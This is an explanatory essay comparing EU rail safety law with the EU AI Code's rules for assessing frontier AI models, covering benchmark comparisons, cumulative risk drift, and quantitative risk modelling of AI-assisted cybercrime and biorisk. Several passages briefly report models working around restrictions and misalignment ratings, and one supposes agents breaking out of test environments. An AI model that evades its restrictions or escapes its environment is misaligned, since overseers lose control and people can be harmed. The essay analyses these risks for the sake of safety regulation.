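
Nobody can judge whether two AI models are similar by comparing their weights the way a rail engineer compares drawings of two crossings. The EU AI Code therefore relies partly on scores from light-weight benchmarks, which are quick, usually automated tests. Developers can easily repeat these tests for every version, but the scores can mislead in several ways.

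One problem is that a benchmark can become saturated, meaning that both models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer show which is more capable. Anthropic dropped one hacking benchmark from the Opus 5 card for this reason. It also stopped relying on a set of AI research tasks because the model had exceeded the best human scores on all but two of them. The Code requires benchmarks that are at least state of the art, which should exclude the most saturated ones, but a benchmark can go out of date between two releases.

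Small differences can also depend on how the developer runs the test. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a test of practical virology and its stronger model, Mythos 5, scored 0.56. For the September card, it updated the test's software, and the scores became 0.55 for Opus 5 and 0.59 for Mythos 5. Anthropic didn't consider the changes meaningful, and it is probably right. But if Opus 5 had been required to score no higher than Mythos 5 as the reference model, it would have failed on the July figures and passed on the September ones.

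A small gain on each step of a task can add up to a large gain on the whole task. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, all of which have to work, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model completes the attack with a probability of 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. A new model that is 2% better at each step, with a success rate of 91.8%, completes it about 18% of the time, an increase of almost half.

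### Whether a new flagship qualifies

A developer's new flagship, the most capable model it sells, normally scores higher than the previous one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. Mythos 5 followed within months. Anthropic found that it did far better than the older Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), but only modestly better than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 then scored higher than Mythos 5 on most tests and had the strongest hacking abilities of any model the company had released.

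None of these models could count as similarly safe with regard to cyberattacks unless its developer could show that the extra ability added no material risk. That would be hard to argue for a large increase in ability, and even harder if the developer advertises the improvement.

Biological risk is a better case for comparing the flagship model, Mythos 5.1, with its predecessor, Mythos 5. Anthropic found only modest gains over Mythos 5, and the biology experts who had tested both models rated the new one as equal or worse. The publicly available version, Fable 5.1, kept the biological safeguards of Fable 5. A developer could therefore argue that the gains are minor and add no material risk.

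Whether the argument works may depend on the edition of the Code. In the PDF edition, the new model must not score higher than the reference model on "relevant" benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute's web edition adds that these benchmarks measure both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. Under the web edition, a flagship model with higher general scores would fail the comparison for every systemic risk, unless the clause on minor increases covered the increase. The PDF edition leaves more room to argue that a higher score in mathematics is irrelevant to biological weapons.

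Showing that a new flagship model is similarly safe to an earlier one also takes much of the work of a full assessment. Anthropic knew that the biological gains were modest because it had run a large set of tests, including sessions with outside experts and a tabletop exercise in which five biologists worked with specialists in using language models. Light benchmarks alone would have been much weaker evidence.

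The table applies the conditions to several kinds of release. In each case, the reference is a model the developer offers on its own servers.

| New release | Can it use Appendix 2? |
|---|---|
| A smaller, cheaper model that is weaker on every relevant test | Usually, if its safeguards are as good |
| A minor update, such as better formatting | Usually, after the developer has rerun the benchmarks |
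| The same model with access to new tools | Doubtful, because the tools may make new kinds of harm possible |
| The same model with published weights | Hardly ever for misuse, because users can remove the safeguards |
| A new flagship | Not for any risk that its new capabilities materially increase |

The route is therefore mostly useful for mid-range models. The European Commission says the safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. But the AI Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and the Code's drafters warned that hundreds of models might pass that mark within a few years. Many of those will be well behind the frontier. It is sensible to spare them a round of external evaluation, because evaluators are scarce and this leaves them free to assess the most advanced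 models.

### Claude Opus 5 as a test case

Opus 5 is one of these in-between models, and Anthropic's case for it clearly argues from a predecessor. Anthropic made that case under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its own framework for catastrophic risks. The policy's rules differ from those in Appendix 2, but it is still useful to ask whether the same evidence would satisfy the Code.

Anthropic's flagship model comes in two versions with the same weights. Fable is for general use, and Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted customers. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and that its tendencies were no more worrying, so it gave Opus 5 the same very low rating for misalignment. It also judged that Opus 5 posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. It therefore ran only automated tests in this area, not expert red-teaming (in which specialists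 try to get dangerous help from the model) or trials of how much the model helps people.

The comparison looks favorable to Opus 5 on cyberattacks. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits and Mythos 5 produced 132. The only relevant change in safeguards is that any user may have Opus 5 search source code for flaws. An assessor might accept this change because Opus 5 is clearly worse than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into attacks.

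The biological comparison is less convincing. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on several automated tests, and the two were statistically indistinguishable on a combined index of general ability. Anthropic still considered Mythos 5 the stronger model, partly because of an experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and none on its second, when it got stuck checking its own work.

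This weakness is plausible, but three runs are very few. A user might also fix it with better instructions, or a developer might in the next update. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same level of biological protection as Opus 4.8, whereas Mythos 5 came with expanded safeguards on biological research. Appendix 2 would require the developer to show that this difference doesn't materially increase the risk.

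Anthropic's decision to leave out the human trials is understandable, because they are expensive and the company thought they were unlikely to change the result. But it makes the argument partly circular. Anthropic skipped the trials on the grounds that the model was no more dangerous than its predecessor, and the trials would have been the best way to check this.

A comparison also carries over any mistake in the assessment of the earlier model. Opus 5 got its very low misalignment rating on 24 July by comparison with Fable 5. According to rud.is, Anthropic's new risk report raised the misalignment risk to low about three weeks later. The rating Opus 5 had inherited was then out of date, although the model itself had not changed.

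### How small increases add up

Even if every comparison is honest, a long series of them can go wrong. Suppose each new model carries 2% more risk than the one before, a difference too small for any benchmark to detect. After 20 releases the risk has grown by a factor of

1.02<sup>20</sup> ≈ 1.49

or 49%, although no developer ever released a model that was noticeably worse than its predecessor. After 35 releases the risk has doubled. A company that releases a model every two months would make 20 releases in a little over three years.

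Rail law deals with a series of small changes through additionality, which adds up all the changes since the last full assessment. The EU AI Code has a partial safeguard, because a reference model from after July 2025 must have gone through the full assessment. A model that was exempted from external evaluation because it was similarly safe to an earlier one arguably hasn't. On this reading, a developer must compare successive exempted models with the same fully assessed model, not with each other, so a tolerance of 2% stays at 2% however many releases follow. But this isn't explicit in the Code, and a developer could argue that the exemption is part of the assessment process, so a model that was lawfully exempted has completed it.

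Developers' own comparisons often form chains, in which each new model is compared with an earlier one. When Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic described its level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. The Opus 5 card then described that model's rate of working around restrictions as comparable to that of Mythos 5. Each statement may be accurate, but "comparable" doesn't specify how close the two rates were or establish that the earlier rate was acceptable.

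The result also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 and slightly worse than Opus 5 on its automated audit of misaligned behaviour. A developer that wanted to show progress could cite only the comparison with Mythos 5, and a critic could respond with the Opus 5 result.

The best protection against drift is to reassess everything periodically without assuming that the last answer was right. Anthropic's policy provides for regular risk reports that cover all its models at once, and the August revision shows that such a report can change an established rating. Under the policy, Anthropic also aims to have independent outsiders review these reports.

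Some comparisons use a trend as the baseline instead of an earlier model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up AI research was in line with current trends. A trend is a sensible baseline for the threshold in question, which concerns a dramatic acceleration of progress. But this is not an argument from a reference system, because when the trend is rising, a model that matches it is still more capable than any model with a service record.

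### Comparing a model with its rivals

Developers sometimes compare a model with what other companies have already released. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge that it is changing its safeguards, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same year, reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack, so a model that only matched existing tools would not reach it.

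Both rules rest on marginal risk, the amount that a release adds to existing risk. The rail route instead requires the resulting risk to be acceptable. A railway can't justify a dangerous crossing by pointing to an equally dangerous one in the next town, because the reference system must itself have an acceptable safety level. Similarly, showing that a model is no riskier than others on the market doesn't establish that its risk is acceptable.

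The distinction matters in practice when every company reasons the same way. Suppose ten companies offer similar models and each company's filters fail against 1% of attackers. If the failures are independent, an attacker who tries all ten models gets through at least one about 10% of the time. Each company can truthfully say it is no worse than the other nine, so the comparison gives none of them a reason to improve.

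Yet marginal reasoning is easier to defend in AI than in rail. A dangerous level crossing in one town doesn't make the crossing in the next town any safer, but somebody who wants help with malware needs only one model. If a capable model that will help is freely available, a second company prevents very little by refusing the same request. Its refusals also deny help to students, doctors and people who defend computer networks. The company might do more good by working on dangers that its own model would add. A strict rule could also drive customers to the least careful developer.

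This defence works only where one model can replace another. It is fairly strong for information that anyone can already get from a public model, but much weaker if the new model is more reliable, easier to use or better at combining the steps. It fails almost completely for accidents. If an agent breaks out of its test environment, the damage it does adds to any done by other companies' agents, so ten such models cause roughly ten times as many accidents as one. Marginal reasoning is therefore poorly suited to loss of control, though it sometimes suits misuse.

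### The exemption for models weaker than a public one

The EU AI Code uses marginal reasoning when it lets developers leave a model's weights unguarded if a more capable model is free to download. A thief who stole the weaker model would get something worse than the free alternative, and the money spent guarding it could protect a more dangerous model instead.

This is a sensible rule about theft, and it leaves the developer's other duties in place. But it doesn't require anyone to show that the public model is safe. The public model would exempt the weaker one even if no regulator had examined it and the company behind it had never signed the Code. A safe reference model must at least have been fully assessed or have no known grounds for concern.

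The comparison of capabilities is also rather crude. A model trained specially for biology might be worse than a public model at most things but better at designing viruses, and the exemption doesn't specify whether such a model counts as inferior. A cautious developer would compare the two on each dangerous ability separately, as Appendix 2 does, and keep guarding the weights if its model was better at any of them.

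Finally, the baseline can only rise. Published weights can't be recalled, so each stronger public model permanently exempts more of the less capable models. Most companies would probably keep guarding the exempted models' weights for commercial reasons, but the Code would no longer require them to. The requirement would have lapsed because the world had become more dangerous, while the exempted models remained as capable as before.

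## Explicit risk estimation in rail and its failure-rate targets

A railway must use explicit risk estimation for any hazard that no code of practice or reference system covers. The European Commission requires the estimate to take existing safety measures into account, but lets the proposer express it in numbers, in qualitative terms or both (Annex I, points 2.5.1 to 2.5.12). For example, an engineer might calculate that a warning light fails once in 50,000 hours, or a panel of signalling experts might agree that such a failure is rare and its consequences minor. According to *Guideline for the application of harmonised design targets (CSM-DT) for technical systems* (Jovicic, 2017), a proposer who has shown by qualitative means that a risk is acceptable doesn't have to add a calculation.

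### Where the criterion comes from

Under point 2.5.2, the risk acceptance criterion must come from or be based on EU legislation or notified national rules, which are rules that a member state has formally reported to the Commission.

Depending on the criterion, the proposer may judge hazards individually or together, and this can decide the outcome. Suppose a national rule allowed at most one death in 1,000 years at a level crossing, and the crossing had five hazards, each expected to cause one death in 2,000 years. Each hazard would pass if judged individually, but together they would cause about one death every 400 years, so the crossing would fail.

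### The two harmonised design targets

EU law supplies numbers for one kind of hazard, the failure of a function of a technical system such as a signal or a door control. Point 2.5.5 sets two harmonised design targets:

| Type of accident | Definition | Maximum failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Typically affects a large number of people and causes multiple deaths | 1 in a billion operating hours (10<sup>−9</sup> per hour) |
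| Critical | Typically affects a very small number of people and causes at least one death | 1 in 10 million operating hours (10<sup>−7</sup> per hour) |

The targets apply where a failure could credibly lead directly to such an accident. Jovicic describes them as similar to the safety levels of civil aviation. He advises proposers to choose between them by how many people the accident would put in danger, since nobody can know in advance how many would die. A "very small number" is typically no more than five. The proposer may not assume a lucky outcome, but doesn't have to assume the worst accident imaginable.

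In the guide's examples on train doors, the target depends on the circumstances. The weaker target applies if one door opens while the train is moving, and the stricter one applies if several doors open and passengers usually stand near them. On a long-distance train where passengers stay in their seats, the weaker target is enough even for several doors.

The target for a single door also applies to each door separately. A fleet of 1,000 trains with 16 doors each, running 5,000 hours a year, accumulates 80 million door-hours annually, so the target would permit up to eight such failures a year across the fleet. The target limits how often a design may fail rather than how many people may die, though most of these failures would probably hurt nobody.

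EU law sets no harmonised target for failures that could injure people but not kill them. The proposer has to find another criterion or show in another way that the risk is acceptable.

### A worked example: points in the wrong position

One of the guide's examples concerns the equipment that checks the position of a set of points. The analysis goes from function to target as follows:

1. The function is to tell the interlocking correctly which way the points lie.
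2. The function fails if the points are in the wrong position and the equipment doesn't detect it. The interlocking may then clear a train to run over them.
3. On a main line, the train could derail, usually with damage to all or much of it.
4. Nothing else would prevent the accident, because drivers rely on the equipment. The train might survive if the points happened to lie straight ahead, but that is luck.
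5. Many people could die, so the target is one failure in a billion operating hours for each set of points.

The designer then estimates the actual failure rate, often with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to combinations of smaller failures. If the rate is too high, the designer has to change the equipment or the way the railway uses it.

A function often depends on many devices, which have to share its permitted failure rate. Acmena, an Australian rail safety consultancy, gives the example of a signalling system that may fail to detect a train at most once in 20 million hours. The system has 8 interlocking controllers, 60 axle counters (which count wheels in and out of a section of track), a power supply and a communications system. Dividing the rate equally among these 70 units allows each to fail only once in 1.4 billion hours. The 20-million-hour limit is Acmena's own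 illustration, not a harmonised target, but a harmonised target can be divided in the same way.

### When a barrier could prevent the accident

A failure leads "directly" to an accident if no additional failure has to occur (point 2.5.8). Jovicic illustrates this with train protection, which stops a train from going further than permitted. On a driverless line, there is no driver to notice that the system has failed, so the strictest target applies. On a conventional line, the driver also obeys the signals, and the system only has to act if the driver makes a mistake. A failure of the system therefore doesn't lead directly to an accident, and the target doesn't apply to the protection system alone.

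In rail law, the driver is a barrier, a measure outside the system under assessment that makes the hazard less frequent or its consequences less severe. Under point 2.5.9, the proposer may use a weaker target if it can demonstrate that barriers achieve the same level of safety. Suppose that in only one of every 100 failures of the protection system, the driver would make a mistake before somebody noticed and repaired the failure. The system could then fail once in 10 million hours, and the dangerous combination of failure and mistake would still occur only once in a billion hours.

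This calculation is only as reliable as the figure of one in 100. The barrier has to be independent of the system, so a backup that shares the system's power supply may not count in full. Jovicic also wants the barrier in the hazard record, with someone responsible for it and a check that it works as well as the proposer assumed. A proposer can't rely on passengers shouting a warning, even if they are likely to do so, unless a documented procedure covers it. Barriers that depend on staff can also complicate approval abroad, because another country's drivers may follow different rules.

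### What the targets are not for

Under point 2.5.6, the targets are for electrical, electronic and programmable equipment. They may not be used as overall safety targets for a country's railway or to design purely mechanical systems. For an axle, Jovicic prefers a code of practice or a reference system, although other forms of risk estimation remain possible. Metal fatigue builds up with use, so a constant failure rate would describe an axle poorly. The targets also don't cover operational or organisational changes, or staff errors in using or maintaining the equipment.

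Even for electronics, the targets are voluntary. The main benefit of meeting them is that a manufacturer can have its assessment recognised in other member states. A country may demand a stricter target only through a notified national rule and only to maintain its existing level of safety (point 2.5.10). A proposer may use a weaker target for a specific hazard if it can show that the existing level of safety will not fall (point 2.5.11).

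### Why meeting the number is not enough

Besides meeting the target and passing on the conditions for safe installation, a proposer must control systematic failures through processes that match the target and are defined in "commonly acknowledged relevant standards" (point 2.5.7). This condition matters most for software.

Hardware can fail at random, as when a memory chip ages or a contact welds shut, and engineers can estimate the failure rate from experience with thousands of similar parts. Redundancy greatly reduces the risk from these failures. If each of two independent computers has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing dangerously in a given hour, both will fail dangerously in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

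Software faults, by contrast, cause only systematic failures, which recur under the same conditions. If a program mishandles a train that reverses halfway through a section of track, two computers running that program will make the same mistake at the same moment, and adding a third wouldn't help.

According to Jovicic, rail standards treat systematic failures as impossible to quantify, so the proposer shows that the numerical target is met for random hardware failures only. A signalling computer can therefore meet the target of one failure in a billion hours even if no one has estimated how often its software fails. He considers controlling systematic failures at least as important as the numerical target.

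For equipment that consists mostly of software, explicit risk estimation therefore depends on recognised standards almost as much as the code-of-practice route does. The main difference is that the proposer first estimates the risk to find out how strict the development process must be. Jovicic allows other ways of showing control, provided they are good engineering practice and the assessment body accepts them.

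### Safety integrity levels and EN 50716

Safety integrity levels link the numerical target to the development process. Jovicic pairs a target of one failure in a billion hours with level 4, the highest, and one failure in 10 million hours with level 2. The software standard then sets out the techniques to use at each level.

That standard is EN 50716, *Railway Applications* (2023), published by CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body. It replaced EN 50128 for signalling software and EN 50657 for software on trains. National bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting versions. EN 50716 applies mainly to new developments, so much of the software now in service will remain under the older rules until someone makes a major change to it.

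The tables in EN 50716 grade each technique as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended or not recommended, or give no recommendation. At level 4, for instance, developers must fully define the software's interfaces and trace requirements through to the code and tests. They should normally also test every branch of the program. A lower category, Basic Integrity, covers software with little or no safety role.

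The tables also list approved combinations of techniques. If a developer uses one of them, the assessor must accept the choice and checks only that the developer applied the techniques correctly. This has almost the same effect as a code of practice, except that the developer must still work out what the software has to do to be safe.

### What the standards say about machine learning

EN 50128 covered artificial intelligence only briefly. Its table of design techniques advised against using it to correct faults, a much narrower use than today's, at safety integrity levels 1 to 4. EN 50716 broadened the entry to artificial intelligence and machine learning in general. It gives no recommendation for Basic Integrity and lists the technique as "not recommended" at levels 1 to 4.

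A developer may still use a technique that is "not recommended" if it records its reasons in the quality assurance plan or a related document. Other clauses are also hard to satisfy. Acmena argues that deep learning can't meet EN 50128's requirement for source code that is readable, understandable and testable, and EN 50716 keeps that requirement. Engineers can read the program that runs a neural network, but the behaviour they care about depends on its weights.

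In an annex, CENELEC explains that the program that trains a network, and the platform that runs it, are conventional software to which the usual rules can apply. The difficulty is the trained result, for which the annex lists four unsolved problems:

- The training data must be accurate and cover enough cases that the network is unlikely to meet an unfamiliar one in service.
- Engineers can't analyse the network's structure, so they don't know how much of its behaviour their tests have covered.
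- Developers use machine learning because it can handle cases nobody specified, which makes it hard to check that it has learned the right function.
- A small change in an image can completely change how the network classifies it, partly because it has learned correlations and not causes.

CENELEC concluded in 2023 that no generally recognised good practice had yet emerged. This is a legal problem as well as a technical one, because point 2.5.7 calls for processes defined in acknowledged standards. Even a developer with an excellent justification for using a neural network would have no such process to cite, and would have to persuade the assessment body to accept another approach.

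The next version of the standard will probably not change this. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment issued for comment in April, adds guidance on machine learning and generative AI but no new technical requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says the plans include clarifying that the table of design techniques is mainly for safety-related functions and doesn't strictly apply to support tools. The amendment should therefore help engineers who write or test code with AI more than those who want to put a neural network inside an interlocking. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* (2026), a catalogue entry for the draft, lists publication for April 2027.

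Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by giving the network no safety role. Acmena considers an AI system that chooses routes for trains and sends requests to the interlocking. A stream of unsafe requests would be dangerous, because the interlocking might eventually fail and accept one. The designer could put a conventional level 2 check between the AI and the interlocking, so that the AI no longer performs a safety function. Or a monitor could switch the AI off if the interlocking rejected more than one request in 24 hours, but that would hand the work back to human controllers, which Acmena warns may not be the safest outcome.

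### Whether a good process justifies a failure rate

EN 50716 doesn't support the conclusion that level 4 software fails at most once in a billion hours, the target associated with that level. CENELEC acknowledges that there is no known way to prove that reasonably complex safety software is free of faults, and the standard gives no failure rates for its techniques. The standard's tables also set the same requirements for levels 3 and 4, so the techniques can't account for the tenfold difference between the failure rates that EN 50129, the related standard for signalling electronics, assigns to those levels.

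Testing can't supply the missing number either, as two papers from 1993 argued. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that the tests would take far too long, which the 3/T bound confirms. Writing several versions of the program and comparing their answers doesn't remove the need for these tests. Engineers could multiply the versions' failure rates only if they knew that the versions failed independently, and demonstrating that would take just as much testing.

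A 1986 experiment had already given evidence against independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately from one specification and ran a million tests on them. The versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance. Using separately written versions can still catch mistakes, and EN 50716 highly recommends it for levels 3 and 4, but it doesn't justify multiplying the failure rates.

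Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If assessors start with almost no idea of the failure rate, and the software then runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another T hours is roughly

t / (t + T)

However long a system has run without failure, that record supports only a 50% chance that it will run that long again without failing. After one year of failure-free testing, the chance of it surviving a billion hours would be about 1 in 114,000.

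The best reply is that assessors usually don't start from ignorance. Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo argued in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013) that a careful process is evidence about whether the software has any dangerous faults at all, and that assessors can combine this with a record of operation. Suppose the process makes an assessor 90% confident that there are none. If there is a fault after all, let x be the probability that the software would still have survived the first t hours. After a clean record of t hours, the probability of another t hours without failure is

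(0.9 + 0.1x<sup>2</sup>) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

This is at least about 97% for any value of x, much better than even odds. For a future 30 times as long as the record, this minimum falls to about 91%, so it then depends almost entirely on the assessor's initial confidence.

This is a good defence of process standards, but it depends on the 90% figure, which no table in EN 50716 provides. A manufacturer could support that figure with its own record. If it had built 100 similar systems in the same way and none had shown a dangerous fault, it could argue that at most about 3% of such systems have one, though some faults might not have appeared yet. The process justifies more confidence than testing alone, but it justifies a particular failure rate only when combined with evidence of this kind.

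The defence is much weaker for machine learning, because hardly anyone expects a neural network that interprets camera images to be error-free. Jens Braband and Hendrik Schäbe instead suggested in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that engineers should treat such a network as a statistical model and count its errors against the permitted rate of random failures. Acmena similarly proposes giving AI a measurable performance target and continuing to monitor it in service.

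Such measurements can be far from the rail targets, as Acmena's own example shows. A camera system reads marker boards beside the track and may miss a board with a probability of at most 0.001% in any third of a second. Acmena equates this with about one failure in a billion hours, apparently by dividing the probability by the 10,800 thirds of a second in an hour. It should have multiplied, because more opportunities to fail mean more failures. Even if the train passed only one board a minute and the system had one chance to miss each, it would miss one about every 1,700 hours, roughly 600,000 times as often as the strictest target permits. Looking at each board several times would help with a passing shadow but not with a board covered in snow, which the camera would miss every time.

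## Estimating the risk of a frontier model

The worst hazards of a new flagship model usually have no code of practice or reference system, so the developer is left with explicit risk estimation. This requires a method that links the model to the harm, data for that method, and a criterion for judging the result. Point 2.5.12 of Annex I also requires the method to reflect the system and its parameters correctly, and the result to be accurate enough to support a decision.

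Engineers can usually do this for a set of points, because they know how the equipment works and have failure records for its parts. Harm from a frontier model often depends on the choices people make, including criminals, their victims and network defenders.

### How a risk model turns a scenario into a number

The research organisation SaferAI has published one of the most detailed methods. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

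1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a form of attack.
2. Break each scenario into inputs that somebody can estimate.
3. Estimate the inputs for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each input would change if a model reached a given score.
6. Combine the answers into a range of possible harm.

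For cyberattacks, the calculation is:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack three times a year, 1% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $10 million. The expected damage is $30 million a year. If a new AI model doubled the number of attacks and raised the success rate to 1.5%, the expected damage would rise to $90 million a year, so the model would have added $60 million.

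An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so its probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities of the stages. Experts estimate the chance that each stage succeeds, assuming the one before it did. Three stages with chances of 20%, 25% and 20% give the 1% in the example.

The experts give a best guess and a range for each input. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then picks a value at random from each range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. A developer can use the resulting distribution to estimate, for example, the chance that damage will exceed $1 billion in a year.

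Building such a model has some value even before anyone fills in the numbers, because it can reveal a stage at which most attackers fail. Both help from AI and a safeguard would matter most at that stage.

### Nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The baseline figures come from sources such as police, government agencies and security firms, and an expert checked each scenario's model. Two benchmarks represent AI ability: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws.

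The team asked 43 security experts to take part, and nine agreed. They worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which required up to 50 sets of estimates from each expert. They then discussed and revised their answers. For the other eight scenarios, the team had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

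With the best AI of October 2025, the estimated risk was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. The estimate was higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single input explained the increases, because AI mostly increased the number of attacks in some scenarios and made attacks more successful or more damaging in others.

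In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce the risk. Claude's explanation was that current tools would hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also attribute the result to the shape of Claude's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline. Cutting off the long upper tail of a range lowers its average, so the estimated risk can fall even if the best guess stays the same.

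The one scenario that both humans and Claude assessed gives some idea of the uncertainty. Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these estimates are multiplied together, the two results for the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts weren't fully consistent either. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline.

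Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They published them so that experts could pinpoint where they disagree, which is difficult when everyone writes "significant risk". That is a good reason to publish them, but a developer would need more than these estimates to accept a risk under the rail method.

The models also leave out the developer's safeguards, because they assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. That may be realistic for published weights, but for a hosted service, point 2.5.1 requires the estimate to take existing safety measures into account. The team suggests multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. This probability would be easy to add to the formula but is hard to estimate.

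In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion of the work on the forum LessWrong, one critic guessed that asking experts directly about the final outcome would work better than this kind of modelling. In reply, the modelling team conceded that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation, and said it was adding other evidence, such as more realistic tests and records of incidents.

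### Asking experts about the outcome

One way to estimate biological risk is to ask experts directly for a probability. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

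The median expert in the survey put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to carry out a demanding piece of virology, and at 0.4% if the models were also protected against misuse and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, within months of the survey.

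A second survey compared forecasts with the results of an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use mid-2025 AI models, including some without their biological safeguards. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the results.

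| Share of novices who completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median prediction | 12% | 27% |
| Median prediction by virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

That is about five people in one group and four in the other, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. It is also weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. But it is still a useful check on the forecasts. In the first survey, most of the experts expected AI to do well on a written test much later than it did. In the second, they greatly overestimated how much practical help it would give. These errors matter because estimating risk from benchmark scores requires inferring practical help from test performance.

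The forecasts of harm varied widely. A quarter of the participants put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The median was 0.3%. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, the median fell to 0.2% and the range narrowed considerably. But they had also seen each other's forecasts, so some of the agreement may have come from copying.

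The second survey's median also fits poorly with the first survey. The first panel's median was 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI had already done so by the time of the second survey, yet the second panel's median was still 0.3%. The panels had different members and answered slightly different questions, so the results don't contradict each other. But a developer that had adopted 1.5% as its estimate would have found it hard to defend a few months later.

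GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published in July 2026, combines a risk model with a survey. The model breaks the risk of data-destroying worms into attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage. GovAI asked security experts and forecasters to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write elite-level attack code. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. GovAI ran this pilot survey in 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, so the respondents were imagining a capability that has since come much closer. The paper concludes that AI companies should test for this capability, a conclusion that requires a much less precise risk estimate than a decision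 to release a model.

### Why nobody can check the estimates

An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that AI risk models can't be checked this way because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. Waiting for the data would defeat the purpose of the models.

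Records are poor even for common crimes. Attackers don't publish their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* concludes that the data on damage are too incomplete to reveal gradual increases caused by AI. A risk model's prediction of a 20% rise might therefore be impossible to check, although a tenfold rise would probably be visible.

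Jackson and colleagues also expect the baseline, meaning what attackers could do without AI, to become harder to establish as attackers build AI into their ordinary work. Researchers can still run experiments like Active Site's, but these measure only a few stages of the path to harm.

### What the accuracy condition requires

Under point 2.5.12, minor changes in the assumptions "shall not result in significantly different requirements". This condition applies to what the developer would have to do, so the estimate may change a lot as long as it leads to the same safety measures.

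In the earlier example, 100 groups, three attacks each, a 1% success rate and $10 million per success gave $30 million a year. Now suppose each of the four inputs could be three times higher or three times lower. If all four are at their highest, the result is 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 times larger, or $2.43 billion. If all four are at their lowest, it is 81 times smaller, or about $370,000. The highest result is

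81 × 81 = 6,561

times the lowest, although every expert was within a factor of three of the best guess.

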